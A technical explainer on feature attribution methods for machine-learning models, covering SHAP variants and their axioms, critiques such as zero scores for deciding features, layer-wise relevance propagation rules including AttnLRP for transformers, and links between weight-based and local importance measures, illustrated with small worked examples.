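- Efficiency: the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. This rules out crediting each symptom with the drop in the expected prediction when that symptom alone is unknown. The patient's symptoms would get 40 points each, or 80 in total for a gap of 60.
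- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares. This rules out using a single fixed order, which would give 20 points to one symptom and 40 to the other.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero. This rules out dividing the gap equally among all the columns in the data.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each share is the sum of the shares for the two functions. This rules out a rule that gives zero to dummy features and divides the gap equally among the rest. The loan applicant's income and credit history would then get −21 points each instead of −30 and −12.

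Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a slightly different list of properties, including consistency, which tree gain lacks. In model B, where a cough adds 10 points, SHAP still gives fever 30 points for the patient with both symptoms and raises cough from 30 to 35.

Lundberg and Lee also argued that symmetry follows from their other properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. A model multiplies three inputs that are usually 0 but are all 1 in the case being explained. Revealing the inputs in one fixed order satisfies the other properties but gives nearly all the credit to the last input, whereas SHAP gives each input about a third. The error doesn't change any SHAP values, but symmetry has to be assumed separately.

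### What the model predicts when a feature is absent

The axioms say nothing about how to calculate v(S) when some inputs are missing. Three versions are common. In the formulas below, x is the case to explain, X is a random case from the data and b is a fixed baseline:

| Version | v(S) | Source of the absent values |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, or interventional | average of f(x on S, X elsewhere) | Background cases, whatever the known values are |
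| Conditional | average of f(X) among cases where X equals x on S | Only cases that share the known values |
| Single-baseline | f(x on S, b elsewhere) | One reference case |

The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, but can differ widely when they are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this with a model that returns one yes/no input and ignores an exact copy of it. Suppose that a lender's model returns 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. The data also record who pays property tax, which the model ignores. Half of the applicants own a home, and exactly those applicants pay the tax. For a homeowner, the prediction of 1 divides as follows:

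| Version | Home ownership (used) | Property tax (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Single baseline: an applicant without a home | 1 | 0 |

In the conditional version, learning that someone pays property tax raises the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1, because only homeowners pay it. Property tax therefore gets all the credit when it is added first and none when it is added second. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axioms apply to v rather than to the model, and the conditional v depends on property tax.

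Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They argue that an attribution should describe how the output responds when someone changes the program's inputs, and changing one input does not change the others, even if they are closely related in the world.

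Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both versions have serious problems. The marginal version runs the model on impossible cases, such as a homeowner who pays no property tax, where training does not constrain the model's output. The conditional version avoids such cases and can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for race or sex, but it requires estimating how features vary together for up to 2^d subsets of the d features.

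Those estimates can be badly wrong. The simplest method averages the predictions for training cases that match the known values exactly. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, as an exact income often is, knowing any one of them leaves only her own case to average. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole gap, and since each feature comes first equally often, they all get equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. The *shapr* package offers better estimators, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for the same purpose, which makes the explanation depend on a second model as well as the one under study.

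Conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. If a hospital records each patient's cough in two identical columns, fever's share for the patient above rises from 30 to 33.3, and each of those columns gets 13.3. Fever now appears to be the main cause of the prediction, although neither the patient nor the prediction has changed. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if a sensitive feature has a perfect copy.

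(The word "interventional" needs care. It usually means the marginal version, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a version in which the absent features respond to the known ones according to a causal diagram.)

### The example network and the choice of background data

For the example network, |x1| + 0.5 relu(x2), the nine equally likely cases can serve as background data. The inputs are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree. Each v(S) is an average of entries in the earlier table of outputs:

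| Known features | Case (2, 2) | Case (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| x1 only | 7/3 | 1/3 |
| x2 only | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

At (2, 2), learning x1 adds 2/3 whether it comes first (7/3 − 5/3) or second (3 − 7/3). The same is true of x2, so each input gets 2/3, and together they account for the rise from 5/3 to 3. At (0, 2), x1 gets −4/3 and x2 again gets 2/3. Together they account for the fall from 5/3 to 1.

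The input x1 gets the largest share even though its value is zero, because zero is the value of x1 that gives the lowest output. Marginal SHAP values are averages of single-baseline values over the background cases, so x1's share of −4/3 can be checked by hand. In six of the nine cases x1 is −2 or 2, and compared with those, x1 = 0 lowers the output by 2. In the other three cases x1 is also 0 and makes no difference. The average is −12/9, or −4/3.

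A different background changes the answer:

| Case (0, 2) compared with | x1 | x2 | Gap to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine cases | −4/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| The baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The baseline (2, 2) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The background should therefore depend on the question. For someone who was refused a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other fixed traits, so that only features she can change receive credit. The average of all cases is a common default, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the average prediction may be one that no real case receives. The example network never outputs 5/3, so perhaps nobody would ask why it output 1 rather than 5/3.

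### How the algorithms compute the values

With 20 features there are more than a million sets S. In the marginal version, calculating v for a single set means running the model once for each background case, so software needs shortcuts.

KernelSHAP works for any model. It picks sets of features, estimates v for each one and fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from yes/no columns showing which features are in S. With suitable weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. A set of size s gets the weight

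(d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) × s × (d − s) ]

With four features, the weight is 1/4 for sets of one or three features and 1/8 for sets of two. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the shares to add up to the gap.

Fitting the regression on every set takes time proportional to 2^d + d³, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets, and its results vary somewhat from run to run. A sample of 2,000 sets with 100 background cases still requires 200,000 model runs to explain one prediction. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but KernelSHAP draws absent features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it computes marginal values. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation fortunate because they regard the marginal version as the right one.

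TreeSHAP is much faster, but it works only for decision trees and collections of them. A tree's prediction for a case depends only on the features along one path, and by additivity, we can add up the shares from each tree. Lundberg, Erion and Lee reduced the running time from trees × leaves × 2^d to trees × leaves × depth². With d = 20 features and trees of depth 5, the last factor falls from about a million to 25.

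TreeSHAP has two versions. The original, path-dependent version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It is meant to estimate conditional values, but *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) shows that it implicitly assumes that the features at the splits are independent of the others. In the homeowner example, the tree never splits on property tax, so path-dependent TreeSHAP gives property tax 0 instead of its true conditional value of 1/4. The interventional version computes marginal values from a background dataset. It was the software's default in 2023, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). An analyst who reports TreeSHAP values should say which version produced them.

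DeepSHAP approximates SHAP values for neural networks. It compares each unit's signal with the signal for a reference input, calculates shares within each small part of the network and multiplies them backwards from the output to the inputs. This takes about as long as a few passes through the network. Lundberg and Lee describe the method with a single reference, the average input. In the example network this is (0, 0), so at (0, 2) DeepSHAP gives x1 a share of 0 and x2 a share of 1. If each of the nine background cases serves as the reference in turn, the averaged results equal the marginal values, −4/3 and 2/3.

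The match is exact here only because each hidden unit has one input. In general, DeepSHAP's results depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of a network that multiplies three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, DeepSHAP assigns 1/4 to each of them and 1/2 to x3. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each input in both cases. DeepSHAP therefore fails implementation invariance, as all three weight-based scores for neural networks did.

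### Are the axioms the right standard?

Kumar and colleagues argue that additivity suits models that are sums, but not others. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that both average zero. If only one input is known, the expected product is still zero, so all the credit goes to whichever input is revealed last. SHAP averages over both orders, so each input always gets half of the output. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5. The equal split is defensible, since neither input changes the expected output without the other, but it doesn't show that one value is extreme and the other close to average.

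Shapley values can also mislead people who want a better outcome. Kumar and colleagues use the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x gets a share of +2. She might conclude that raising x further would help, but her output is already at its maximum.

Lundberg and Lee offer some evidence that people find Shapley values natural. In one experiment, they asked 52 people how to split $5 that three men had won because their best score on a quiz was 5. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, for which the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In this and a similar test with 30 people, the most common answers matched SHAP much better than they matched rival methods. Both tests used simple stories with an obvious baseline of zero, though, so they provide little evidence about how people would explain a prediction for an applicant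 with 40 correlated features.

The uniqueness of Shapley values depends on which axioms are chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that single-baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a longer list of axioms, but replacing one of those axioms leads to a different method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rates of change along a straight line from the baseline to the case. For the model (x1 + x2)³ with inputs 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both methods divide the full 216, and it is hard to say which division is better.

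Some objections to SHAP depend on how its axioms are read. If a model adds two inputs that both equal 2, their Shapley values differ when their averages differ. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the input further from its average moves the prediction further from the average prediction. That reply is convincing if the question is why this case differs from a typical one, which is what SHAP measures.

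### When the deciding feature scores zero

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang make a more radical objection in *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and they show that a relevant feature can have a SHAP score of zero while irrelevant ones do not. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two independent yes/no inputs:

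| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it. But x1 gets a SHAP score of 0 and x2 gets 1/4. The average prediction is 3/4. If x1 is added first, it raises the expected prediction from 3/4 to 1. If x2 is added first, it raises the expected prediction to 5/4, and x1 then lowers it to 1. SHAP averages x1's effects over the two orders, 1/4 and -1/4, which gives x1 its score of 0.

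*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the problem beyond tables this small to regression models whose output changes smoothly. Choosing between marginal and conditional values doesn't solve it, since the two agree when the inputs are independent. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many studies that rely on SHAP. They quote a defence of SHAP based on its record of discoveries in leading journals, and reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

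A better defence is that SHAP and relevance measure different things. SHAP explains why the prediction is 1 rather than 3/4, and on average x1 does nothing to close that gap. Relevance concerns what would guarantee the prediction. The examples show that a feature can score zero and still be important, though they don't show that SHAP miscalculates anything. An auditor who dropped every feature with a zero score could therefore lose the one that settled the decision.

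Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep the Shapley formula but replace v. Their v(S) is 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction, or one close enough to it, and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates these scores. For complex models it checks only a sample of cases, so a "guarantee" means that no sampled case contradicts it.

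Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1. The average overlap, ignoring the signs of the SHAP values, ranged from 0.84 for a small decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods, though that is hard to reconcile with the results for the simplest models. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two methods measure different things.

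The new scores also lose information. In the example network, no single input guarantees the exact output at (2, 2) or at (0, 2), so both inputs get 1/2 in both cases. SHAP shows that x1 raised the output in one case and lowered it in the other. The loan applicant's income and credit history would also get 1/2 each if a guarantee had to fix her exact score, the kind of equal split that additivity rules out for SHAP. The new scores work better for yes/no decisions, where a guarantee is meaningful, than for numerical predictions.

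Other modifications keep the expected prediction and use causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Owning a home causes someone to pay property tax, so in the conditional version of the homeowner example, ownership would get the full 1/2 and the tax nothing. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead changes how absent features respond to known ones, and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. Both methods require the analyst to have some causal knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

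## How does layer-wise relevance propagation trace one prediction back to its inputs?

Unlike SHAP, LRP runs the network only once, on the case being explained. It assigns the output a relevance equal to the prediction, then works backward, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it until it reaches the inputs. Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so that the inputs' relevances add up to the prediction.

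Conservation alone doesn't determine how a unit should divide its relevance among its inputs. Suppose an output of 2 is the sum of +3 from one input and −1 from another. Dividing the 2 in proportion to their absolute sizes gives the inputs 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to 2, but the positive 0.5 wrongly indicates that the second input raised the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a rule must also give relevance the correct sign. Their basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to the signed contributions, which gives 3 and −1.

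### The basic rule

Let x(i) be the signal from unit i, and w(i,j) the weight from unit i to unit j. The contribution of i to j is z(i,j) = x(i) × w(i,j), and z(j) is the sum of all contributions to j plus its bias. The relevance of unit i is then

R(i) = Σ [ z(i,j) / z(j) ] × R(j)

where the sum runs over all the units j that i feeds.

In the example network at (2, 2), the output of 3 is the sum of 2 from unit A, 0 from unit B and 1 from unit C. These contributions are also the units' relevances. Each unit has only one input, which receives all of the unit's relevance, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 1.

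At (0, 2), units A and B output 0, and the network's output of 1 comes entirely from unit C. The relevances are therefore 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. Inside units A and B the rule would divide 0 by 0, which by convention counts as 0. SHAP gave x1 a share of −4/3 here.

Under the basic rule, an input of zero gets zero relevance, because each of its contributions is a weight multiplied by zero. The result therefore depends on how the data are coded. Suppose a lender adds 10 points for homeowners. If the lender codes owning as 1 and renting as 0, a homeowner gets 10 points of relevance for her housing. If the lender codes renting as 1 and owning as 0, the same formula becomes 10 − 10 × renting, and her housing gets no relevance.

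This problem can be partly fixed for images, because pixels usually have a known range. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, list a rule for the first layer that takes the range into account. A black pixel, with a value of zero, can then get relevance if a bright pixel in its place would have reduced a unit's sum. The rule wouldn't help x1 at (0, 2), though, because units A and B have no relevance to pass on.

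### Gradient times input

Bach and colleagues emphasised that LRP differs from methods based on derivatives. For the basic rule in relu networks, however, the two turn out to be the same. To see this, write each unit's relevance as its signal times a factor, R(j) = x(j) × c(j), with a factor of 1 for the output. The basic rule then becomes

R(i) = x(i) × Σ w(i,j) × [ x(j) / z(j) ] × c(j)

The sum is the factor c(i). In a relu unit, x(j) / z(j) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, the same as the slope of the relu function. The formula for c(i) is therefore the chain rule, and c(i) is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with x(i). An input's relevance is its value times its gradient. At (2, 2), the gradients of the example network are 1 and 0.5, and multiplying each by 2 gives 2 and 1 again.

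*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves this for networks whose only nonlinear function is relu. Sarpong and Commey state the result for networks without biases, but *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already shown that it also holds with biases if z(j) includes them.

With other activation functions, the ratio x(j) / z(j) differs from the slope. For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z(j). The sigmoid function returns 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio becomes very large when the sum z(j) is close to 0. At z(j) = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, although the slope is about 0.25. A few features can then receive most of the relevance.

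### What biases absorb

Biases also absorb part of the relevance. A unit with bias b(j) passes on only R(j) × (1 − b(j) / z(j)) to its inputs. In the lender's formula, the applicant's score of 550 consists of 90 points from income, 60 from credit history and the constant of 400, so the constant absorbs 73% of the relevance.

Bach and colleagues suggest that the bias's part can be redistributed over the inputs if necessary. Dividing it equally would give income 290 points and credit history 260, which add up to 550, but 200 of the points given to each input have nothing to do with the applicant. SHAP avoids this problem by explaining only the difference from the average prediction, in which the bias cancels out.

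### NNexplainer: the basic rule run forwards

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) presents NNexplainer, which multiplies each input's value forward through the weights and keeps a separate total for each input at every unit. At each unit, it multiplies these totals by a "transformation rate", the unit's output divided by its weighted sum.

That rate is the ratio x(j) / z(j) in the formula above. Both methods take every path from an input to the output, multiply the input's value by the weights and ratios along the path, and add up the results. NNexplainer does this forwards and LRP backwards, which doesn't change the sum, so NNexplainer reproduces LRP's basic rule exactly. On the example network, it gives the two inputs 2 and 1 at (2, 2), and 0 and 1 at (0, 2). Oh compares NNexplainer with SHAP and LIME, but not with LRP.

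Oh's test case is a Boston district for which a network predicts a median house price of $29,060. The inputs' contributions add up to this amount, but some are much larger than the price. The number of rooms contributes +$71,670, and the ratio of pupils to teachers −$24,980. The district doesn't border the Charles River, so its value for that input is 0 and the input contributes nothing, even if the network would predict a higher price for a riverside district.

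NNexplainer gives the share of residents whom the data class as "lower status" a contribution of −$8,560, while SHAP gives it +$2,140, because the two methods make different comparisons. SHAP compares the district with the average, and the district's share of 7.5% is low for the area, so it raises the price. Oh rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1, so NNexplainer in effect compares the district with the lowest share in the data, and any higher share lowers the price. Because this comparison with zero is built in, NNexplainer needs no additional data and always gives the same answer for the same model, which Oh counts as an advantage.

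In a second test, Oh trained another network to imitate a random forest. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.97 with the forest's, but the number of rooms now lowered the predicted price for the same district. Oh concludes that the forest and the first network follow different rules. Another possible reason is that the method multiplies the slope at one point by the input's whole distance from zero, so a small local difference between two models can reverse the sign of a large contribution.

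### Rules for deep networks

In deep networks, the basic rule has the same weakness as the gradient. The slope can change abruptly between two almost identical inputs, which researchers call gradient shattering, and the resulting maps of relevant pixels look like noise. The other common rules change how a unit divides its relevance:

| Rule | Share of unit j's relevance that goes to i |
|---|---|
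| Basic | z(i,j) / z(j) |
| Epsilon | z(i,j) / (z(j) + ε), where ε has the same sign as z(j) |
| Gamma | (z(i,j) + γ z⁺(i,j)) / (z(j) + γ z⁺(j)) |
| Alpha-beta | α z⁺(i,j) / z⁺(j) − β z⁻(i,j) / z⁻(j), where α − β = 1 |

Here z⁺(i,j) is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and z⁺(j) is the total of the positive contributions, including a positive bias. The terms marked with a minus sign are defined the same way for negative contributions. The gamma formula applies to units with a positive sum.

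Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives +5 from one input and −4.9 from another:

| Rule | Input contributing +5 | Input contributing −4.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bach and colleagues introduced epsilon because the basic rule's shares can grow without limit when contributions nearly cancel. Epsilon reduces these shares by absorbing some of the relevance, and a very large epsilon absorbs all of it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large epsilon, 0.1, to get smoother results for a network trained on a chaotic system of three variables. The results still resemble gradient times input and, like that method, implicitly compare the input with zero.

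The alpha-beta rule keeps the shares small without losing relevance to a stabilising term. It normalises the positive and negative contributions separately, and the analyst chooses how much weight each gets. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) The later gamma rule favours positive contributions to a degree set by γ. As γ grows, the rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

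Ignoring negative contributions altogether has a cost. If every layer uses α = 1 and β = 0, a positive prediction can't give any input negative relevance, which is the fault that Bach and colleagues found in dividing by absolute sizes. A lender couldn't use such a map to find what counted against an applicant. (Such maps can also stay nearly the same when someone randomises some of the network's parameters.)

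Analysts therefore use different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the last layers of an image classifier, and epsilon for the upper layers more generally. In the lower layers, where it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt, they prefer rules that favour positive contributions and so give relevance to groups of pixels. In their example of a network recognising a rooster, most of the relevance falls on the bird's head and comb when they use epsilon in the last two layers and α = 1, β = 0 in the layers below.

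Deep Taylor decomposition also offers a theoretical argument for mixing rules. It treats each unit as a small function and explains the difference between the unit's actual inputs and a reference point. The basic rule corresponds to a reference point at zero. Epsilon moves the reference point towards the actual inputs, and in the example above, where ε equals the unit's sum, the reference point lies halfway between zero and those inputs. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a reference point for every unit, which is harder to interpret than the single baseline or background dataset that SHAP requires. Samek and colleagues note that the alpha-beta rule fits this theory only when α = 1 and β = 0.

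### One function, two explanations

In relu networks, the basic rule depends only on the function that the network computes, because the gradient does. The other rules also depend on how the network computes it. The part |x1| of the example network can again be written as 2 relu(x1) − relu(x1 + 5) + 5, which leaves the output unchanged in all nine cases. At (2, 2), the relevances of x1 and x2 are:

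| Rule | Network as first given | Network with relu(x1 + 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.69, 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2, 1 | 1.38, 0.46 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2, 1 | 1.2, 0.3 |

With the last rule, x1 is twice as relevant as x2 in one network and four times as relevant in the other. The second network's output is the sum of +4, −7, +1 and a bias of +5. The rule leaves out the −7 and assigns half of the relevance to the bias, although the bias only offsets part of the −7. The rules that reduce noise in deep networks are therefore not implementation invariant. An ε of 1 is unusually large, and with a very small ε the relevances in the two networks would be almost the same.

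### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, an attention layer gathers information from other tokens. It computes a score for each pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer multiplies the information from each token by these attention weights. Other layers normalise the signals by dividing them by their typical size.

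The rules above were designed for weighted sums, so these operations need rules of their own. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons why gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed the following rules:

| Operation | Difficulty | Rule in AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Its outputs are positive even when all scores are zero | Use gradient times input and let a bias absorb the rest |
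| Multiplying two signals | Applying the usual rule to both would count the relevance twice | Give half to each signal |
| Normalisation | Gradient times input adds up to almost zero | Treat the divisor as a constant and pass the relevance through unchanged |

Normalisation causes a problem because doubling all the signals barely changes the result. The gradients then offset each other, and nearly all the relevance goes to the bias.

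Some earlier methods enforced conservation in softmax by giving the bias's share of the relevance to the inputs. An input of zero could then get relevance, which the next step divided by a number close to zero. In one example, relevances reached 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while those from AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. The 2022 method avoided this problem by treating the attention weights as constants, but it then couldn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. AttnLRP can explain this, but it does so poorly when one attention weight is close to 1, because softmax then barely responds to changes in the scores and the bias absorbs almost all of the half that went to the attention weights.

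Giving half the relevance to each signal also breaks implementation invariance. As with DeepSHAP, when three inputs are multiplied, their shares depend on which two the network multiplies first.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on language models in two ways. For film reviews and Wikipedia text, they replaced tokens in order of relevance and measured how much faster the model's confidence fell when the most relevant tokens went first than when the least relevant did. For questions about a passage, they measured how often the most relevant token lay in the correct answer. Higher is better in every column:

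| Method | Film reviews (LLaMa 2) | Wikipedia (LLaMa 2) | Questions (Mixtral) | Questions (Flan-T5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 2022 version of LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

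On the first two tests, gradient times input is barely better than chance, so the special rules make a large difference in transformers. Their lead over the best alternative is smaller, and they have no lead on Flan-T5. The question-answering tests also assume that the model relies only on the passage containing the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite true.

For image transformers, most of the improvement came from the gamma rule. It raised the score of the 2022 method from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP scored 6.19. KernelSHAP scored 4.71 but required too much computation to run on the language models. The best value of γ varies with the model and dataset, so an analyst has to tune it.

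The main advantage of layer-wise relevance propagation over methods that alter the input is that it needs less computation. A memory-saving form of AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many tokens the text has. A method that removes one token at a time needs a forward pass for each, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes. AttnLRP's disadvantage is its memory use, which grows with the square root of the number of layers even in the memory-saving form.

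LRP also assigns a relevance score to every hidden unit. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a unit in the language model Phi-1.5 that responded to text about cold and contributed to the answer "Arctic" when the prompt asked where ice bears live. When they switched it off and amplified another unit associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This confirms that the units affect the output, but one prompt isn't enough to establish how reliably relevance finds such units.

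Later work fills gaps in the method. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the ordinary layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) pointed out that existing versions also ignored the signals that encode each token's position in the text. Leaving them out breaks conservation and loses any relevance due to position.

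Other researchers have made LRP easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies it to the graph of operations that software already builds to compute gradients, and aims to handle any model without architecture-specific code. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP for forecasting models as the input times a modified gradient, in a single backward pass, and averages the absolute relevances over many cases to get a global score. LRP takes little computation, so it can also run while a model is in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does this with AttnLRP's rules to reduce false statements by models that process both text and other media.

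## When do the two kinds of measure agree, and what does each leave out?

The two kinds of measure are closely related. LRP and connection weights both multiply weights along the paths through a network, and the SHAP values of a linear model follow directly from its coefficients. Simple algebra shows where the two kinds differ.

### Linear models

In a linear model, marginal SHAP gives each input w × (x − mean), where w is the coefficient. Averaging the absolute values over all cases gives

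mean absolute SHAP = |w| × average distance of x from its mean

Standardised coefficients use the standard deviation instead, so the two scores differ only in how they measure the spread of the data. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 80% of the standard deviation. If the lender's data have that shape, mean absolute SHAP is about 40 points for income and 24 for credit history, compared with standardised coefficients of 50 and 30.

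The difference is larger for rare events. A past bankruptcy lowers the score by 200 points. The 1% of applicants who have one get a SHAP value of −198 for it, and everyone else gets +2. The mean absolute SHAP value is about 4 points, compared with a standardised coefficient of 20, and it makes bankruptcy look a tenth as important as income.

The link extends to models that add up a separate curve for each input. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that, when inputs are independent, a SHAP value in such a model is the height of the input's curve minus the curve's average height. When the curve is a straight line, its slope is the coefficient, but no single slope describes a curve that bends.

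### Networks with one hidden layer

For a relu network with one hidden layer, let w(i,h) be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v(h) the weight from h to the output. The two scores are then

gradient times input = x(i) × Σ w(i,h) × v(h), summed over the units active in this case

connection weight = Σ w(i,h) × v(h), summed over all units

The connection weight leaves out the input's value and which units are active. If every unit is active in every case, the network is linear on those cases, and gradient times input equals the input's value times its connection weight.

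In the example network, at most one of units A and B is active for any input, so gradient times input gives x1 a score of 2 at both x1 = 2 and x1 = −2. The connection weight includes both units, and their contributions cancel.

Averaging slopes over data can leave the same problem, because positive and negative slopes cancel just as they do in the weights. Each hidden unit is active in three of the nine cases, so the average slope is 0 for x1 and 1/6 for x2, a third of their connection weights. But the average also depends on which inputs occur. If x1 were always 0 or 2, with equal probability, its average slope would be 1/2, while its connection weight would still be 0.

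### Does training bring them together?

Squaring the weights prevents them from cancelling. The sum of the squared weights leaving an input is 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. The corresponding local measure is the squared slope, which averages 2/3 for x1 and 1/12 for x2. Both scores rank x1 first, but x1 scores twice as high as x2 on squared weights and eight times as high on average squared slope.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, found that training tends to make these two measures similar. They compared whole matrices, which also have an entry for each pair of inputs. On four tasks that involved classifying photographs of faces, the correlation between the first layer's weights and the averaged slopes was above 0.97. On 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85.

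In one network trained to detect lipstick, both measures gave the eyes high importance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked this by altering the test images. Giving every face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by less than 4%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27%. The weights had revealed a real flaw without any test images. But the two measures agree less in networks that start training with large weights, and someone who receives only the finished model may not know how large its initial weights were.

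Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the agreement is exact for linear networks of any depth if the layers start balanced, which roughly means that neighbouring layers have weights of matching size. For a network with one output, each input's squared weights are then proportional to its squared coefficient. If the layers start unbalanced, a penalty on large weights during training gradually balances them.

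The proof doesn't extend to relu networks. Tansley and colleagues give relu(x1) + relu(x2) as a counterexample. The slopes for x1 and x2 are both 1 in a quarter of the cases, so the matrix of averaged slopes has a nonzero entry for the pair, but the matrix computed from the weights has a zero there because no hidden unit receives both inputs. Adding a unit that receives x1 + x2 makes the two matrices proportional, even though the unit has an outgoing weight of 0 and so doesn't affect the output. A similar unit that receives only x1 could double the score the weights give x1 without changing any prediction.

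### In trees, gain is already an average

For decision trees, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) define a local version of gain in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. For a single case, it adds up the change in impurity at each split on the feature along the case's path down the tree. The average of these local scores over the training cases exactly equals the usual global score.

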